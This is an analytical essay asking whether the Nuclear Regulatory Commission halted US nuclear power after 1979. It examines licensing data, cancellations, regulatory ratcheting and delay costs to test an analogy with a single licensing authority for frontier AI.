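# Did one regulator halt nuclear power in the United States? The licensing stall after 1979 and its use as evidence about a single AI authority

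## How US reactors were licensed, and the argument drawn from the stall

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. A company needs its approval to build and to run a commercial power reactor. From 1980 to 2011 the NRC issued no construction permits for such reactors. This gap began just after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, and many people concluded that the agency had halted nuclear power. In an executive order of May 2025, quoted in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development".

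People now cite the same history as evidence about artificial intelligence. Suppose the law required one public body to approve every frontier AI system, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, before its developer could deploy it. To judge whether that body would stall AI as the NRC allegedly stalled reactors, we first need to know who decided what in American nuclear power.

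### The agencies, the utilities and the states

Congress created the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: continuing to make nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency. Both wrote as NRC staff historians, which may have influenced their account of the NRC, but they are fairly severe on the AEC.

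One of their cases shows how the AEC could put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a more complex and less familiar type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it lacked the information to say the reactor would be safe there. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit. Congress responded the next year by requiring a public hearing on every reactor application, as a remedy for an agency that approved too readily. It also gave the advisory committee a basis in statute and made the committee's reports on licensing cases public.

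By the late 1960s the AEC had critics on both sides. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff's caseload grew by about 600 percent while the staff grew by about 50 percent. Walker and Wellock estimate that a construction permit took about a year on average to process in 1965 and over 18 months by 1970. Longstreth and colleagues give a much steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Utilities complained of delay, and one executive likened the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Other critics thought the AEC too lax on radiation limits, reactor safety and the siting of plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters and opponents of nuclear power came to agree that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over regulation on 19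 January 1975, and a separate Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion. President Nixon had asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing during the energy crisis of 1973–74, presumably hoping for faster approvals.

The process depends on private demand. An electric utility decides to build a plant, orders it from a manufacturer such as General Electric or Westinghouse, raises the money and applies to the regulator. The order usually comes before the application, so when orders fall, applications fall later. The utility expects to recover its costs from its customers, which depends on the state utility commission that sets its rates.

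In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the federal government regulates radiological safety, while the states decide on "need, reliability, cost, and other related state concerns". Because it accepted that California had acted for economic reasons, the Court upheld a state law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste. It also observed that an NRC license could not compel a utility to build a reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2023) describes the same division of authority as current law.

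### From application to full power

The reactors of the 1970s and 1980s went through a two-step licensing process, which the NRC's rules set out in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Applicants can still use it, but since 1989 they have also been able to seek a combined licence that covers both steps.

A utility first needs a construction permit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a guide for the public, the utility submits a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental review, financial and antitrust statements, and an assessment of the need for the plant. NRC staff check that the application is complete, examine the design and the site, and publish a safety evaluation report. They also write an environmental impact statement, first as a draft for comment and then in final form. The Advisory Committee on Reactor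 Safeguards reviews the application and the staff's safety findings in a public meeting and reports to the five commissioners. A licensing board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members then holds a hearing, where members of the public can make statements or petition to join the case as full parties. If the application passes the reviews and the hearing, the NRC issues the permit and the utility may build.

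The utility may not yet run the reactor. During construction it completes the design and applies for an operating licence, submitting a final safety analysis report, an updated environmental report and emergency plans. NRC staff and the advisory committee review safety again. The law does not require a hearing at this stage, but anyone whose interests the plant might affect can petition for one. Once the NRC is satisfied, the utility loads fuel and tests the reactor at low power, and the agency then authorises full power.

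Licensing had two steps because reactor designs in the 1950s were too new for anyone to settle every safety question before construction began. The AEC granted construction permits on "reasonable assurance" that a plant could operate without undue risk, and deferred unresolved questions to the operating stage. This let construction start early, but the utility had spent most of its money before the regulator gave a final answer, and the requirements could change in between.

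The time between the two approvals varied greatly, even at one site. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, Unit 1 received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence in July 1976. Unit 2 received its permit in May 1974 and its licence in August 1987. Longstreth and colleagues use the pair to illustrate the delays after 1979. It is a good illustration, but the dates alone cannot show why Unit 2 took more than twice as long.

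### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut itself down, pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators missed this because their instruments indicated that the valve had closed and no gauge measured the water over the core. They relied instead on the water level in a neighbouring vessel, the pressurizer, which was filling up. Fearing that it would fill completely, they cut the emergency cooling water to a trickle. Water no longer covered the core, which overheated, and about half of it melted.

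The containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, did not break. Of the 66 million curies of iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped, by Walker and Wellock's account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The political damage was much greater. Some 144,000 people left the area over five days, many of them after headlines warned of a hydrogen explosion, and in one survey opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time. An expert commission appointed by President Carter criticised the NRC for focusing on licensing at the expense of safety. The agency suspended new operating licences and tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning. It lifted the suspension in steps in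 February and August 1980.

### Two ways of counting what a plant costs

Much of the dispute over the NRC's role is about cost. A plant's final bill includes its overnight cost and interest during construction. The overnight cost is what the plant would cost if the utility could build it at once, with no interest to pay. Interest during construction is the financing cost that builds up before the plant earns anything.

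A hypothetical plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, which the utility pays in equal instalments at the end of each year with money borrowed at 10 percent. If construction takes six years, interest adds about $290 million. If the same work takes twelve years, interest adds about $780 million, even though the overnight cost is the same. A delay at the end is especially expensive. If the six-year plant sits idle for a year after it is finished, interest adds about another $130 million.

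A regulator can therefore make a plant more expensive by requiring changes, which raise the overnight cost, or by causing delays, which add interest. But interest also grows for reasons unrelated to the regulator. At a rate of 15 percent, interest on the six-year plant comes to about $460 million. A utility that slows its own project because it is short of cash or no longer needs the power also pays for the delay, just as it would if it were waiting for a licence.

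Comparisons of total cost can obscure why reactors became more expensive. Walker and Wellock compare Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, which received its operating licence in 1960, with Seabrook in New Hampshire, licensed in 1990. Yankee Rowe cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts and Seabrook over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or roughly $220 and $5,200 per kilowatt. The Seabrook figure includes thirty years of general inflation as well as any effects of changes in design, financing and regulation, and the totals do not separate them.

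### The argument in five steps

The argument from reactors to AI runs as follows.

1. New approvals of nuclear plants stopped after 1979.
2. The NRC's acts were the main cause.
3. They could be the main cause because nobody could build a reactor without the NRC's consent.
4. A single AI authority, meaning one public body whose approval the law requires before anyone deploys a frontier AI system, would have the same power and the same incentives.
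5. So such an authority would halt or greatly slow the deployment of AI.

Premise 1 can be checked by counting, but the result depends on whether one counts orders, construction permits or operating licences. A plant could receive its permit in one decade and its licence in the next. The order of events also matters. If utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, the NRC's response to it cannot explain why they stopped, although earlier regulation might.

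Premise 2 is a causal claim and is harder to test. It could be true even if the NRC never turned down an application, because an agency that keeps adding requirements can make a plant too expensive to finish. Critics call this regulatory ratcheting. The relevant evidence includes studies that estimate how much each cause contributed to the rise in construction costs, and the record of what utilities did when the NRC later granted approvals. The main rival explanation is that demand for electricity fell short of forecasts while borrowing became expensive. If that is right, we would expect utilities to have cancelled coal plants too, even though those needed no NRC licence.

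The law bears on premise 3. A veto point is any body whose refusal is enough to stop a project, and the NRC was one by statute. How many others there were remains an open question. Where a state government, a utility commission or a lender could also stop a plant, the fact that the NRC had a veto does not show who stopped a particular plant.

Premise 4 makes two claims, one about a regulator's power and one about its incentives, and the history of the AEC is a reason to assess them separately. The AEC held the same legal veto over reactors that the NRC inherited, yet in 1956 it approved one over the doubts of its own advisers. Since a veto does not determine how an agency will use it, the premise depends mostly on the claim about incentives. The usual argument is that a regulator is blamed for an accident it failed to prevent but hears few complaints about plants that were never built. For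 nuclear power, one can check this against the NRC's mandate and its conduct under pressure from Congress and industry. For AI, the evidence has to come by analogy, which depends on whether delay would cost a developer as much as it costs a utility with a half-built plant, whether developers could deploy elsewhere, and what the law would require the authority to weigh.

The argument's conclusion has a stronger form, that a single AI authority would halt AI, and a weaker one, that it would greatly slow it. Evidence that licensing lengthened reactor construction or raised its cost supports the weaker form but does not prove the stronger. If something other than the NRC stopped the reactors, the nuclear case would no longer be evidence that a single AI authority would stop AI, though such an authority might still do so for other reasons.

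## What stopped after 1979, and what did not

People who say that the NRC halted nuclear power rarely specify how. An agency can refuse applications, suspend its decisions, attach conditions that are too expensive to meet, or discourage companies from applying. Each would show up differently in the official record, which supports some of these explanations much better than others.

### Four meanings of "halt"

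A refusal is a formal decision to deny one application after examining the plant, usually with written reasons that the applicant can appeal. Refusals should be easy to find, because each has a date and a named plant. If the NRC stopped nuclear power this way, there should be a series of denied applications after 1979.

A suspension applies to all applicants at once, whatever the merits of their plants. It would appear as a gap in approvals with identifiable start and end dates. Approvals should then resume if the applicants can afford to wait, but a long suspension can use up their money.

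Costly conditions are harder to detect. The agency approves plants, or is willing to, but its demands make them uneconomic. Approvals would continue, but plants would take longer to build and cost more, and some utilities would abandon projects that already had permits. A count of licences cannot show why, because a utility that ran out of money for other reasons would look the same in the record.

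Deterrence leaves the least evidence, because a utility that expects years of review and shifting requirements may never apply. But applications would also stop if utilities did not need more power, and the licensing record alone is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

The four can also work together. For example, a suspension adds interest to the cost of a finished plant and may deter later applicants.

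### Permits stopped, but operating licences did not

Two official series cover the whole period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* and the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011* agree on the number of construction permits and full-power licences in every year up to 2011. The EIA series also counts low-power licences.

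| Period | Construction permits | Low-power licences | Full-power licences | Operable units at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 23 | 14 | 15 | 55 |
| 1975 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 57 |
| 1976 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 63 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 67 |
| 1978 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 70 |
| 1979 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 71 |
| 1981–85 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 96 |
| 1986–90 | 0 | 18 | 21 | 112 |
| 1991–96 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 109 |
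| 1997–2011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 104 |

Premise 1 of the argument is correct for construction permits, and the NRC also issued no combined licences until 2012. Permits fell sharply after 1974 but recovered to 15 in 1977 and 13 in 1978, before the accident. This column is a poor guide to timing, because utilities had applied for the permits some years before the NRC issued them. Someone who looked only at it could reasonably suspect that the accident, or the NRC's response to it, had ended the permits.

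The last permit was issued in 1979, though accounts of the stall often say 1978. Neither series names the plants behind that year's two permits, but they were almost certainly Jamesport 1 and 2, on Long Island, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved in January, before the accident. The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists Jamesport as cancelled in 1980, after its permits had been granted. The mistaken date may come from confusing permits with orders or applications, since Walker and Wellock date the last orders and the last applications to 1978.

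The NRC continued to issue operating licences after 1979, and the number of reactors available to produce electricity grew. It issued no full-power licences in 1979 but 51 between 1980 and 1996, all but two of them by 1990. It issued nine in 1985 and eight in 1987, more than in any year since 1974. The number of operable units, meaning reactors with a full-power licence, rose by more than 60 percent, from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 at the end of 1990.

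These reactors were among the many that already had construction permits. By the end of 1979 the AEC and the NRC had issued 177 construction permits and 81 full-power licences, leaving 96 reactors with a permit but no full-power licence. Utilities had already abandoned a few of these, so roughly 90 remained. More than half of the 90 received full-power licences by 1996. Utilities cancelled at least 35 others after 1979, according to the list of abandoned projects.

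This is strong evidence against the claim that the NRC shut nuclear power down altogether, but weaker evidence about its effect on new projects. A utility with a nearly finished plant will accept almost any requirement that lets it finish, and the NRC would have to leave a billion-dollar plant unused to refuse it a license. Neither pressure exists when a utility is still deciding whether to build. An agency could in principle license every completed plant and still prevent anyone from starting another.

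### The licensing pause

The suspension of operating licences after the accident affected several reactors that were finished or nearly finished. In October 1979 the commissioners also took back the staff's authority to issue permits and licences, so each one needed the commissioners' own approval.

North Anna 2 in Virginia was one of the plants that had to wait. In December 1979 the state's attorney general, Marshall Coleman, wrote to the NRC's chairman to seek assurance that the application was under active review and to ask when a licence might come. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) replied on 9 January that its general counsel considered his letter an *ex parte* communication, meaning contact with the people deciding a case outside the formal proceeding. A minority of the commissioners disagreed. The episode is minor, but it shows that not all the political pressure on the NRC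 after the accident was for delay.

In February 1980 the agency lifted the pause for fuel loading and low-power tests, and North Anna 2 received a licence for both on 11 April. The commissioners approved full-power operation on 20 August, and a full-power licence then replaced the April one (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980). It was the first issued since the accident nearly 17 months earlier. Walker and Wellock count more than 40 other reactors that received full-power licences over the next nine years. Many of these decisions met little opposition, although Shoreham and Seabrook became long public fights.

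The annual figures slightly exaggerate the pause, because the NRC had issued no operating licences in the first three months of 1979 either. It had issued full-power licences at a rate of four a year in 1977 and 1978, so a 17-month gap would have delayed about six reactors. That was expensive for their owners, but the pause was far too short to explain three decades without a construction permit, unless it changed what utilities expected from the NRC.

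Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the damaged reactor, waited much longer. It was shut down for refuelling when the accident happened. It was undamaged and already had a full-power licence, but the NRC did not let it restart until 1985. It is fair to say that the regulator halted this plant for six years. The series above do not show this because they count any licensed reactor as operable, whether or not it is running.

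### Byron and Zimmer

Refusals have to be looked for case by case. The annual series have columns for approvals but not refusals, and the list of abandoned projects records when a utility announced a cancellation or notified the NRC in writing. If a utility gave up because it had lost, or expected to lose, its case before the regulator, the list would still show an ordinary cancellation. Two plants came closer than most to being refused outright.

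In January 1984 a licensing board refused to authorise operating licences for Byron, a two-reactor plant that Commonwealth Edison was completing in northern Illinois. No board had previously turned down a plant at that stage. The board objected to the plant's quality assurance, the inspections and records a builder uses to show that a plant matches its approved design. It had lost confidence in Commonwealth Edison's supervision of its contractors, especially those doing electrical work.

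Commonwealth Edison appealed. In May an NRC appeal board sent the case back for more hearings on the company's reinspection of its contractors' work, and in October the licensing board approved the plant. Unit 1 received its full-power licence in February 1985 and Unit 2 in January 1987. The board had been willing to refuse an almost finished reactor, which must have worried every other utility with one. But the refusal concerned a defect that the company could address with evidence, and it lasted nine months.

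In November 1982 the NRC ordered Cincinnati Gas & Electric to stop all safety-related construction at Zimmer, an 810-megawatt reactor on the Ohio River near Cincinnati that its owners estimated was about 97 percent complete. The NRC had found extensive failures of quality assurance, and it wanted the company to show that it could manage the remaining work and verify what it had already built. A 1983 estimate put the full cost at up to $3.5 billion, about double what the owners had spent. In January 1984 they abandoned the reactor and decided to convert the plant to burn coal.

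Zimmer is one of the cancelled plants that best support blaming the NRC. The usual alternative explanation, that the utility no longer needed the electricity, fits badly because the owners went on to build a coal plant on the same site. Without the NRC's order to stop work, they would presumably have tried to finish the reactor. But the NRC set conditions for resuming work rather than refusing a licence, and the owners decided that meeting those conditions would cost too much.

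Whether the conditions were excessive depends on how much of the problem was bad construction and how much was missing paperwork. Missing paperwork can be almost as expensive to fix when the welds are already behind concrete. In either case, the NRC issued the order in response to one builder's failures, and it granted other reactors three full-power licences in 1983 and six in 1984. Zimmer therefore does not represent the whole industry, though it shows how a regulator can end a project without rejecting it.

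### The applications still waiting in 1979

Reactors whose construction permits were still pending are a better test of whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped new building. According to the NRC's list, there were about 28 such commercial reactors at the start of 1979. Utilities had cancelled all of them by the end of 1983.

The number leaves out Clinch River, a demonstration breeder reactor that depended on federal money, and Perry 2 in Ohio, which is listed as still under permit review when its owner cancelled it in 1994. That status looks like an error, since the reactor had received its permit in the 1970s. The entries for Tyrone 1 and 2 in Wisconsin may also have been swapped, in which case the total is 27.

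The table below compares these cancellations with those of reactors whose owners already had permits. It uses the categories in the list, apart from the two exclusions just described.

| Year of cancellation | Reactors still waiting for a permit | Reactors with a permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4 | 0 |
| 1980 | 10 | 5 |
| 1981 | 4 | 4 |
| 1982 | 8 | 9 |
| 1983 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 21 |

For almost three years after the accident, applicants for construction permits did not know what the NRC would require of them. The agency settled the terms for operating licences first, since those plants were already built. In 1981 it published requirements for the pending construction permits in a report, NUREG-0718. It then made them a binding rule, section 50.34(f) of its regulations, which took effect in February 1982.

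The rule drew heavily on what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island. Each applicant had to do a risk study of its plant and design the control room with human error in mind. Instruments had to show operators directly whether relief valves were open or closed, which would have exposed the stuck valve in 1979. The containment had to withstand the hydrogen that a badly damaged core can produce.

By then only five utilities were left, with ten reactors among them. The rule listed the five projects by name: Allens Creek in Texas, Black Fox in Oklahoma, Pebble Springs in Oregon, Perkins in North Carolina and Skagit/Hanford in Washington. Their owners cancelled eight of the reactors in 1982 and the last two in 1983.

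The timing of these cancellations could suggest that the NRC caused them. Applicants dropped 18 of the 28 reactors between 1979 and 1981, when nobody could say what a permit would require. A utility can hardly price a plant or borrow for it without knowing what it has to build. New construction was in effect suspended too, for about twice as long as full-power licences were. The remaining applicants withdrew within two years of the final terms, as we would expect if the terms were too expensive.

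But utilities also abandoned reactors that already had construction permits. Between 1980 and 1983 they cancelled 21 of these, nearly as many as the 24 still waiting for a permit. Jamesport received its permits before the accident and was cancelled the year after it. The same list includes 23 reactors that dropped out of permit review between 1974 and 1978. Whatever was driving utilities away began before Three Mile Island, and it also affected projects the NRC had already approved.

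All 28 reactors without permits were cancelled, while most of the roughly 90 with permits survived beyond 1983. The missing permits may have made the difference. But utilities short of money would have produced the same pattern even if the NRC had no influence, because they would have cancelled the plants they had spent least on and tried to finish the rest. Reactors without permits were nearly always the least advanced, so the cancellation figures fit both explanations.

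A sixth applicant, Offshore Power Systems, provides a little more evidence. The company was set up to mass-produce floating reactors and had applied for a licence to manufacture them, and the new rule covered its application too. It was the only one of the six to pursue its application to the end, and the NRC granted the licence under the post-accident requirements in 1982. The company never built a reactor under the licence because it had no customers. Its first two reactors were meant for a New Jersey utility, Public Service Electric & Gas, which had cancelled them in 1978. The case was unusual, though, and a licence to manufacture is not a permit to build at a particular site.

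The NRC has since applied most of the same requirements to combined licences, so utilities could evidently meet them. But we would need the utilities' own calculations from before they cancelled to know how much it would have cost to change designs from the early 1970s to meet them, and whether Black Fox or Perkins could have borne that cost. A withdrawal is the utility's decision, and its public explanation may be incomplete. A company that expects to ask its state commission to let it recover its spending from customers has a reason to blame others for the cancellation.

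### The applications that never came

According to Walker and Wellock, the NRC received no applications for construction permits after 1978. It therefore had no new commercial reactors to approve or refuse from 1984 until utilities began applying for combined licences in 2007. For most of the 32 years without a permit, the table shows zeros because there were no applicants.

This undermines the simplest version of the story, in which utilities kept asking to build reactors and the NRC kept saying no. The licensing process may still have deterred utilities from applying. Walker and Wellock write that by the late 1980s the complexity of licensing seemed to be a major deterrent to utilities that might consider building. That is a significant concession from the agency's own historians, but they offer it as a general impression, without figures or testimony from utilities. They also warn that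 their findings on events after 1979 are preliminary and do not rest on extensive research in primary sources.

The last applications came before the accident, so the licensing pause and the new rules cannot explain the earlier decline in applications. Any regulatory cause of that decline must lie in older requirements. The pause and the new rules may well be part of the reason applications did not recover, because a utility considering a reactor in 1985 knew what had happened to North Anna 2, Byron and Zimmer.

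The shortage of applicants may also have helped to discourage new ones. As it issued the last operating licences, the NRC moved its attention and resources from licensing new plants to supervising existing ones. That was sensible when there were no new applications, but it probably left the agency with fewer people who had ever reviewed a new reactor. A utility considering an application in the 1990s would have faced a regulator that was out of practice.

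## Regulatory ratcheting: how rules can stop a technology without refusing it

The NRC could have stopped nuclear power without refusing anyone, by making reactors too expensive or too risky for utilities to build. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, assembled data on reactor licensing in the second half of the twentieth century and found no rejected licences. Utilities withdrew every application that failed. Critics of the NRC blame these withdrawals on regulatory ratcheting, named after the tool that turns in only one direction.

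### What counts as ratcheting

Regulatory ratcheting occurs when an agency keeps tightening its requirements and rarely loosens them, without a matching gain in safety. An agency is not ratcheting if it often adds rules but also drops outdated ones, or if it becomes stricter because reactors turn out to be more dangerous than engineers had thought. Plants might still become more expensive in either case, so rising costs alone are not evidence of ratcheting.

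General inflation is the easiest alternative explanation for rising plant costs to rule out, because costs rose greatly even after adjusting for it. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff describes sixfold growth in real costs, which he attributes to the greater complexity and scope of new reactors and to closer regulatory surveillance. In *Nuclear Power*, the physicist Bernard Cohen compares large plants that the same builders finished in the early 1970s and in 1983. The typical cost rose from about $170 million to $1.7 billion while consumer prices rose by a factor of 2.2, so the real cost rose by a factor of about 4.5.

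Bad management is harder to rule out. Cohen's comparison helps because the builders were the same, but a company that managed a simple plant well may have managed a more complex one badly. A better test would compare plants that different companies built under the same rules in the same years. If their costs differed widely, the rules could not explain the difference, although they might still explain why even the best-run projects became more expensive.

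Justified tightening is the hardest to separate from ratcheting, because someone has to judge each rule on its merits. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) blames regulation for much of the increase in construction costs, but accepts that early requirements had serious gaps. By its account, designers did not consider earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Tornado requirements came only after a company applied to build where tornadoes were common. Later analysis showed that both hazards were much more widespread than assumed. The stricter rules that followed raised costs, but it would be odd to call them ratcheting.

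### From a new rule to a cancelled plant

Ratcheting does the most damage when a new requirement applies to a plant that is already partly built. Two-step licensing made this likely, because utilities often started building before they had finished the design. Starting early was partly the industry's own choice, and Benson notes that many critics have blamed it for delays and overruns.

Meanwhile, the requirements kept changing. According to a count cited by the Institute for Progress, the number of NRC regulatory guides, in which the staff describe acceptable ways of meeting the rules, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Benson found that new guides on design and construction peaked at 36 in 1973 and revisions to them at 30 in 1978. Such counts probably overstate the change, since the guides were not binding and some early ones may only have explained existing rules. But both peaks came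 before Three Mile Island, early enough to have discouraged applications in the 1970s.

A new rule can force builders to redo finished work. A designer can easily plan for a pipe to pass through a beam, but once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut it, reinforce it or reroute the pipe, which can affect other systems nearby. At Diablo Canyon in California, even small changes took days or weeks, and there were thousands of them. When two components got in each other's way, the crew had to document the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing. Meanwhile, they moved to another job and later had to move back.

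Constant changes also made it impossible to fix the scope of the work in advance. Utilities therefore often had to pay contractors their costs plus a fee, which gave the contractors little reason to economise.

The schedule then slipped. A 1980 study of craft workers at nuclear sites, which the Institute for Progress cites, found that they lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours to redoing work. New rules can cause all three kinds of delay, but so can poor planning, which is one reason it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of management.

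As the schedule slips, interest builds up on what the utility has already spent. Some utilities give up, and others finish at a cost that puts off any company thinking of building next. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described nuclear power as "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider". The office examined demand, costs, public acceptance and utility management as well as regulation, and any of these could have put a utility off.

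### What delay costs

The hypothetical $1 billion plant, whose owner pays in equal instalments at the end of each year, is one case of a general formula. With overnight cost C, T years of construction and annual interest rate r, each instalment is C/T. The first gathers interest for T − 1 years and the last gathers none, so the total when construction ends is:

Total cost = C × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT)

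The table shows the factor by which this multiplies the overnight cost, and how much a plant's total cost rises if construction takes twelve years rather than six.

| Interest rate | Multiplier, 6 years | Multiplier, 12 years | Increase in total cost from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.13 | 1.33 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.29 | 1.78 | 39% |
| 15% | 1.46 | 2.42 | 66% |

At 10 percent, doubling the construction time raises the total cost by about 39 percent. Cohen writes that changes during construction often doubled the time. If the new rules also raise the overnight cost by 25 percent, the total rises by about 73 percent.

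The timing of the delay also matters. For the $1 billion plant on its six-year schedule, again at 10 percent, a two-year halt before the utility has spent anything adds no interest. The same halt adds about $150 million after three years of spending, and about $270 million after the plant is finished. A regulator that settles its requirements before construction can therefore take longer over them at much less cost to the utility.

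These figures overstate the real burden when prices are rising quickly, because inflation reduces the value of the money the utility repays. If interest is 10 percent and inflation is 7 percent, the real interest rate is about 3 percent, and stretching construction from six years to twelve raises the real cost by roughly 10 percent. The same delay costs almost four times as much at 15 percent interest as at 5 percent.

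### Fire protection and the post-accident rules

Whether the rules of this period were ratcheting depends on what they required and why. Some of the most expensive rules followed a fire in March 1975 at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. A technician looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and, by Walker and Wellock's account, nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. A single fire at the plant could damage the cables of both a system and its backup.

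In 1980 the NRC issued detailed fire rules for plants that were already running. A utility had three ways to protect the equipment needed to shut a reactor down. It could put a barrier between the two sets of cables that would resist fire for three hours. It could separate them by 20 feet, with nothing flammable between them, and install detectors and automatic sprinklers. Or it could combine a one-hour barrier with detectors and sprinklers. These requirements are cheap to meet while a plant is being designed, but can be very expensive once it is built and cables run through crowded rooms.

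The NRC's fire rules addressed a real danger, but they can be criticised for prescribing the same distances and barriers in rooms where the risk was very different. The NRC granted many exemptions, and in 2004, when the rules were more than twenty years old, it let utilities choose a fire-protection programme based on the risk at their own plants instead.

The accident at Three Mile Island led to a much broader set of requirements. The NRC drew up an action plan in 1980 and in November sent utilities NUREG-0737, a clarified list of the requirements. Operating plants and applicants for operating licences had to install instruments that showed directly whether relief valves were open and whether the core had enough cooling. They also had to rewrite their emergency procedures, add a technical adviser to each shift and set up emergency management centres.

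Most of these items matched something that had gone wrong in the accident. Walker and Wellock report that similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but that nobody had collected the information and passed it on. It is hard to argue that the NRC should have left these gaps alone.

The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that the post-accident changes added 10 percent to a new plant's labour costs and 15 percent to its materials costs. If that is right, the changes account for a modest part of the real increase in costs since the late 1960s. But the estimate leaves out half-built plants, whose owners also had to pay for removing finished work and for the delay.

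The NRC did relax some requirements later. In 2003 it stopped requiring hydrogen recombiners, which remove hydrogen from the containment, because it had concluded that they would do little good in a severe accident. But in 1997 the commissioners had voted to require a containment spray system in a new Westinghouse design, although the NRC's own risk assessment methods indicated that the design was "safe enough" without it. Walker and Wellock present this as evidence that the NRC still put layers of backup equipment ahead of risk calculations. This looks more like ratcheting than the valve indicators do, though the commissioners could reasonably answer that the calculations were uncertain and the spray system would provide protection if they were wrong.

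### Radiation limits

Radiation standards are the usual example of a rule with no natural stopping point. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses. Under this model every reduction in exposure does some good, so the NRC requires plants to keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Critics say that any reduction a plant can afford will come to seem reasonable, so savings elsewhere can be used up on further reductions.

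The early history gives this some support. In 1969 two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, claimed that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most specialists, and the AEC itself, thought this greatly exaggerated the risk. Yet in June 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that in effect cut permissible releases from plants by a factor of about 100. Walker and Wellock write that the agency wanted to add a margin of protection, reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal. Many of the critics were unimpressed because they doubted the AEC would enforce the guidelines.

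However, the final rule did limit what counted as "reasonably achievable", at least for releases to the public at the design stage. When the NRC adopted the design objectives in 1975, it told utilities to add further equipment for treating releases only where this cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem avoided among people living within 50 miles. A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, equal to one rem for one person or a thousandth of a rem for each of a thousand people. One can argue that the $1,000 threshold was too high.

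Loosening the standards proved much harder than tightening them. In June 1990 the NRC proposed exempting very small quantities of radioactive material from its controls if they exposed no one to more than 1 millirem a year, about the average dose that people near Three Mile Island received from the accident. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC eventually deferred the plan. The episode is probably the clearest illustration of why rules might get stricter but not looser.

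The health risk of low radiation doses remains in dispute. Cohen argues that the linear model grossly overstates it, although he acknowledges that scientists are split. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* takes a similar view. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, defend both the model and ALARA against recent pressure to abandon them, some of which comes from AI companies that want nuclear power for their data centres. They object that nobody has a well-researched and tested alternative. That is a good reason not to discard the standards in a hurry, but it does not show that every measure a plant took under them was worth the money.

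### The backfit rule

The NRC tried to limit its own demands. A backfit is a change that a regulator requires in a plant already approved, under construction or running. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that allowed it to order a backfit only if the change would substantially increase protection of the public and the gain justified the cost. The agency kept this test after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987. The court held that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding what the law's basic standard, adequate protection of the public, required. The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988 that kept the cost test for improvements beyond that standard, and the court upheld it the next year.

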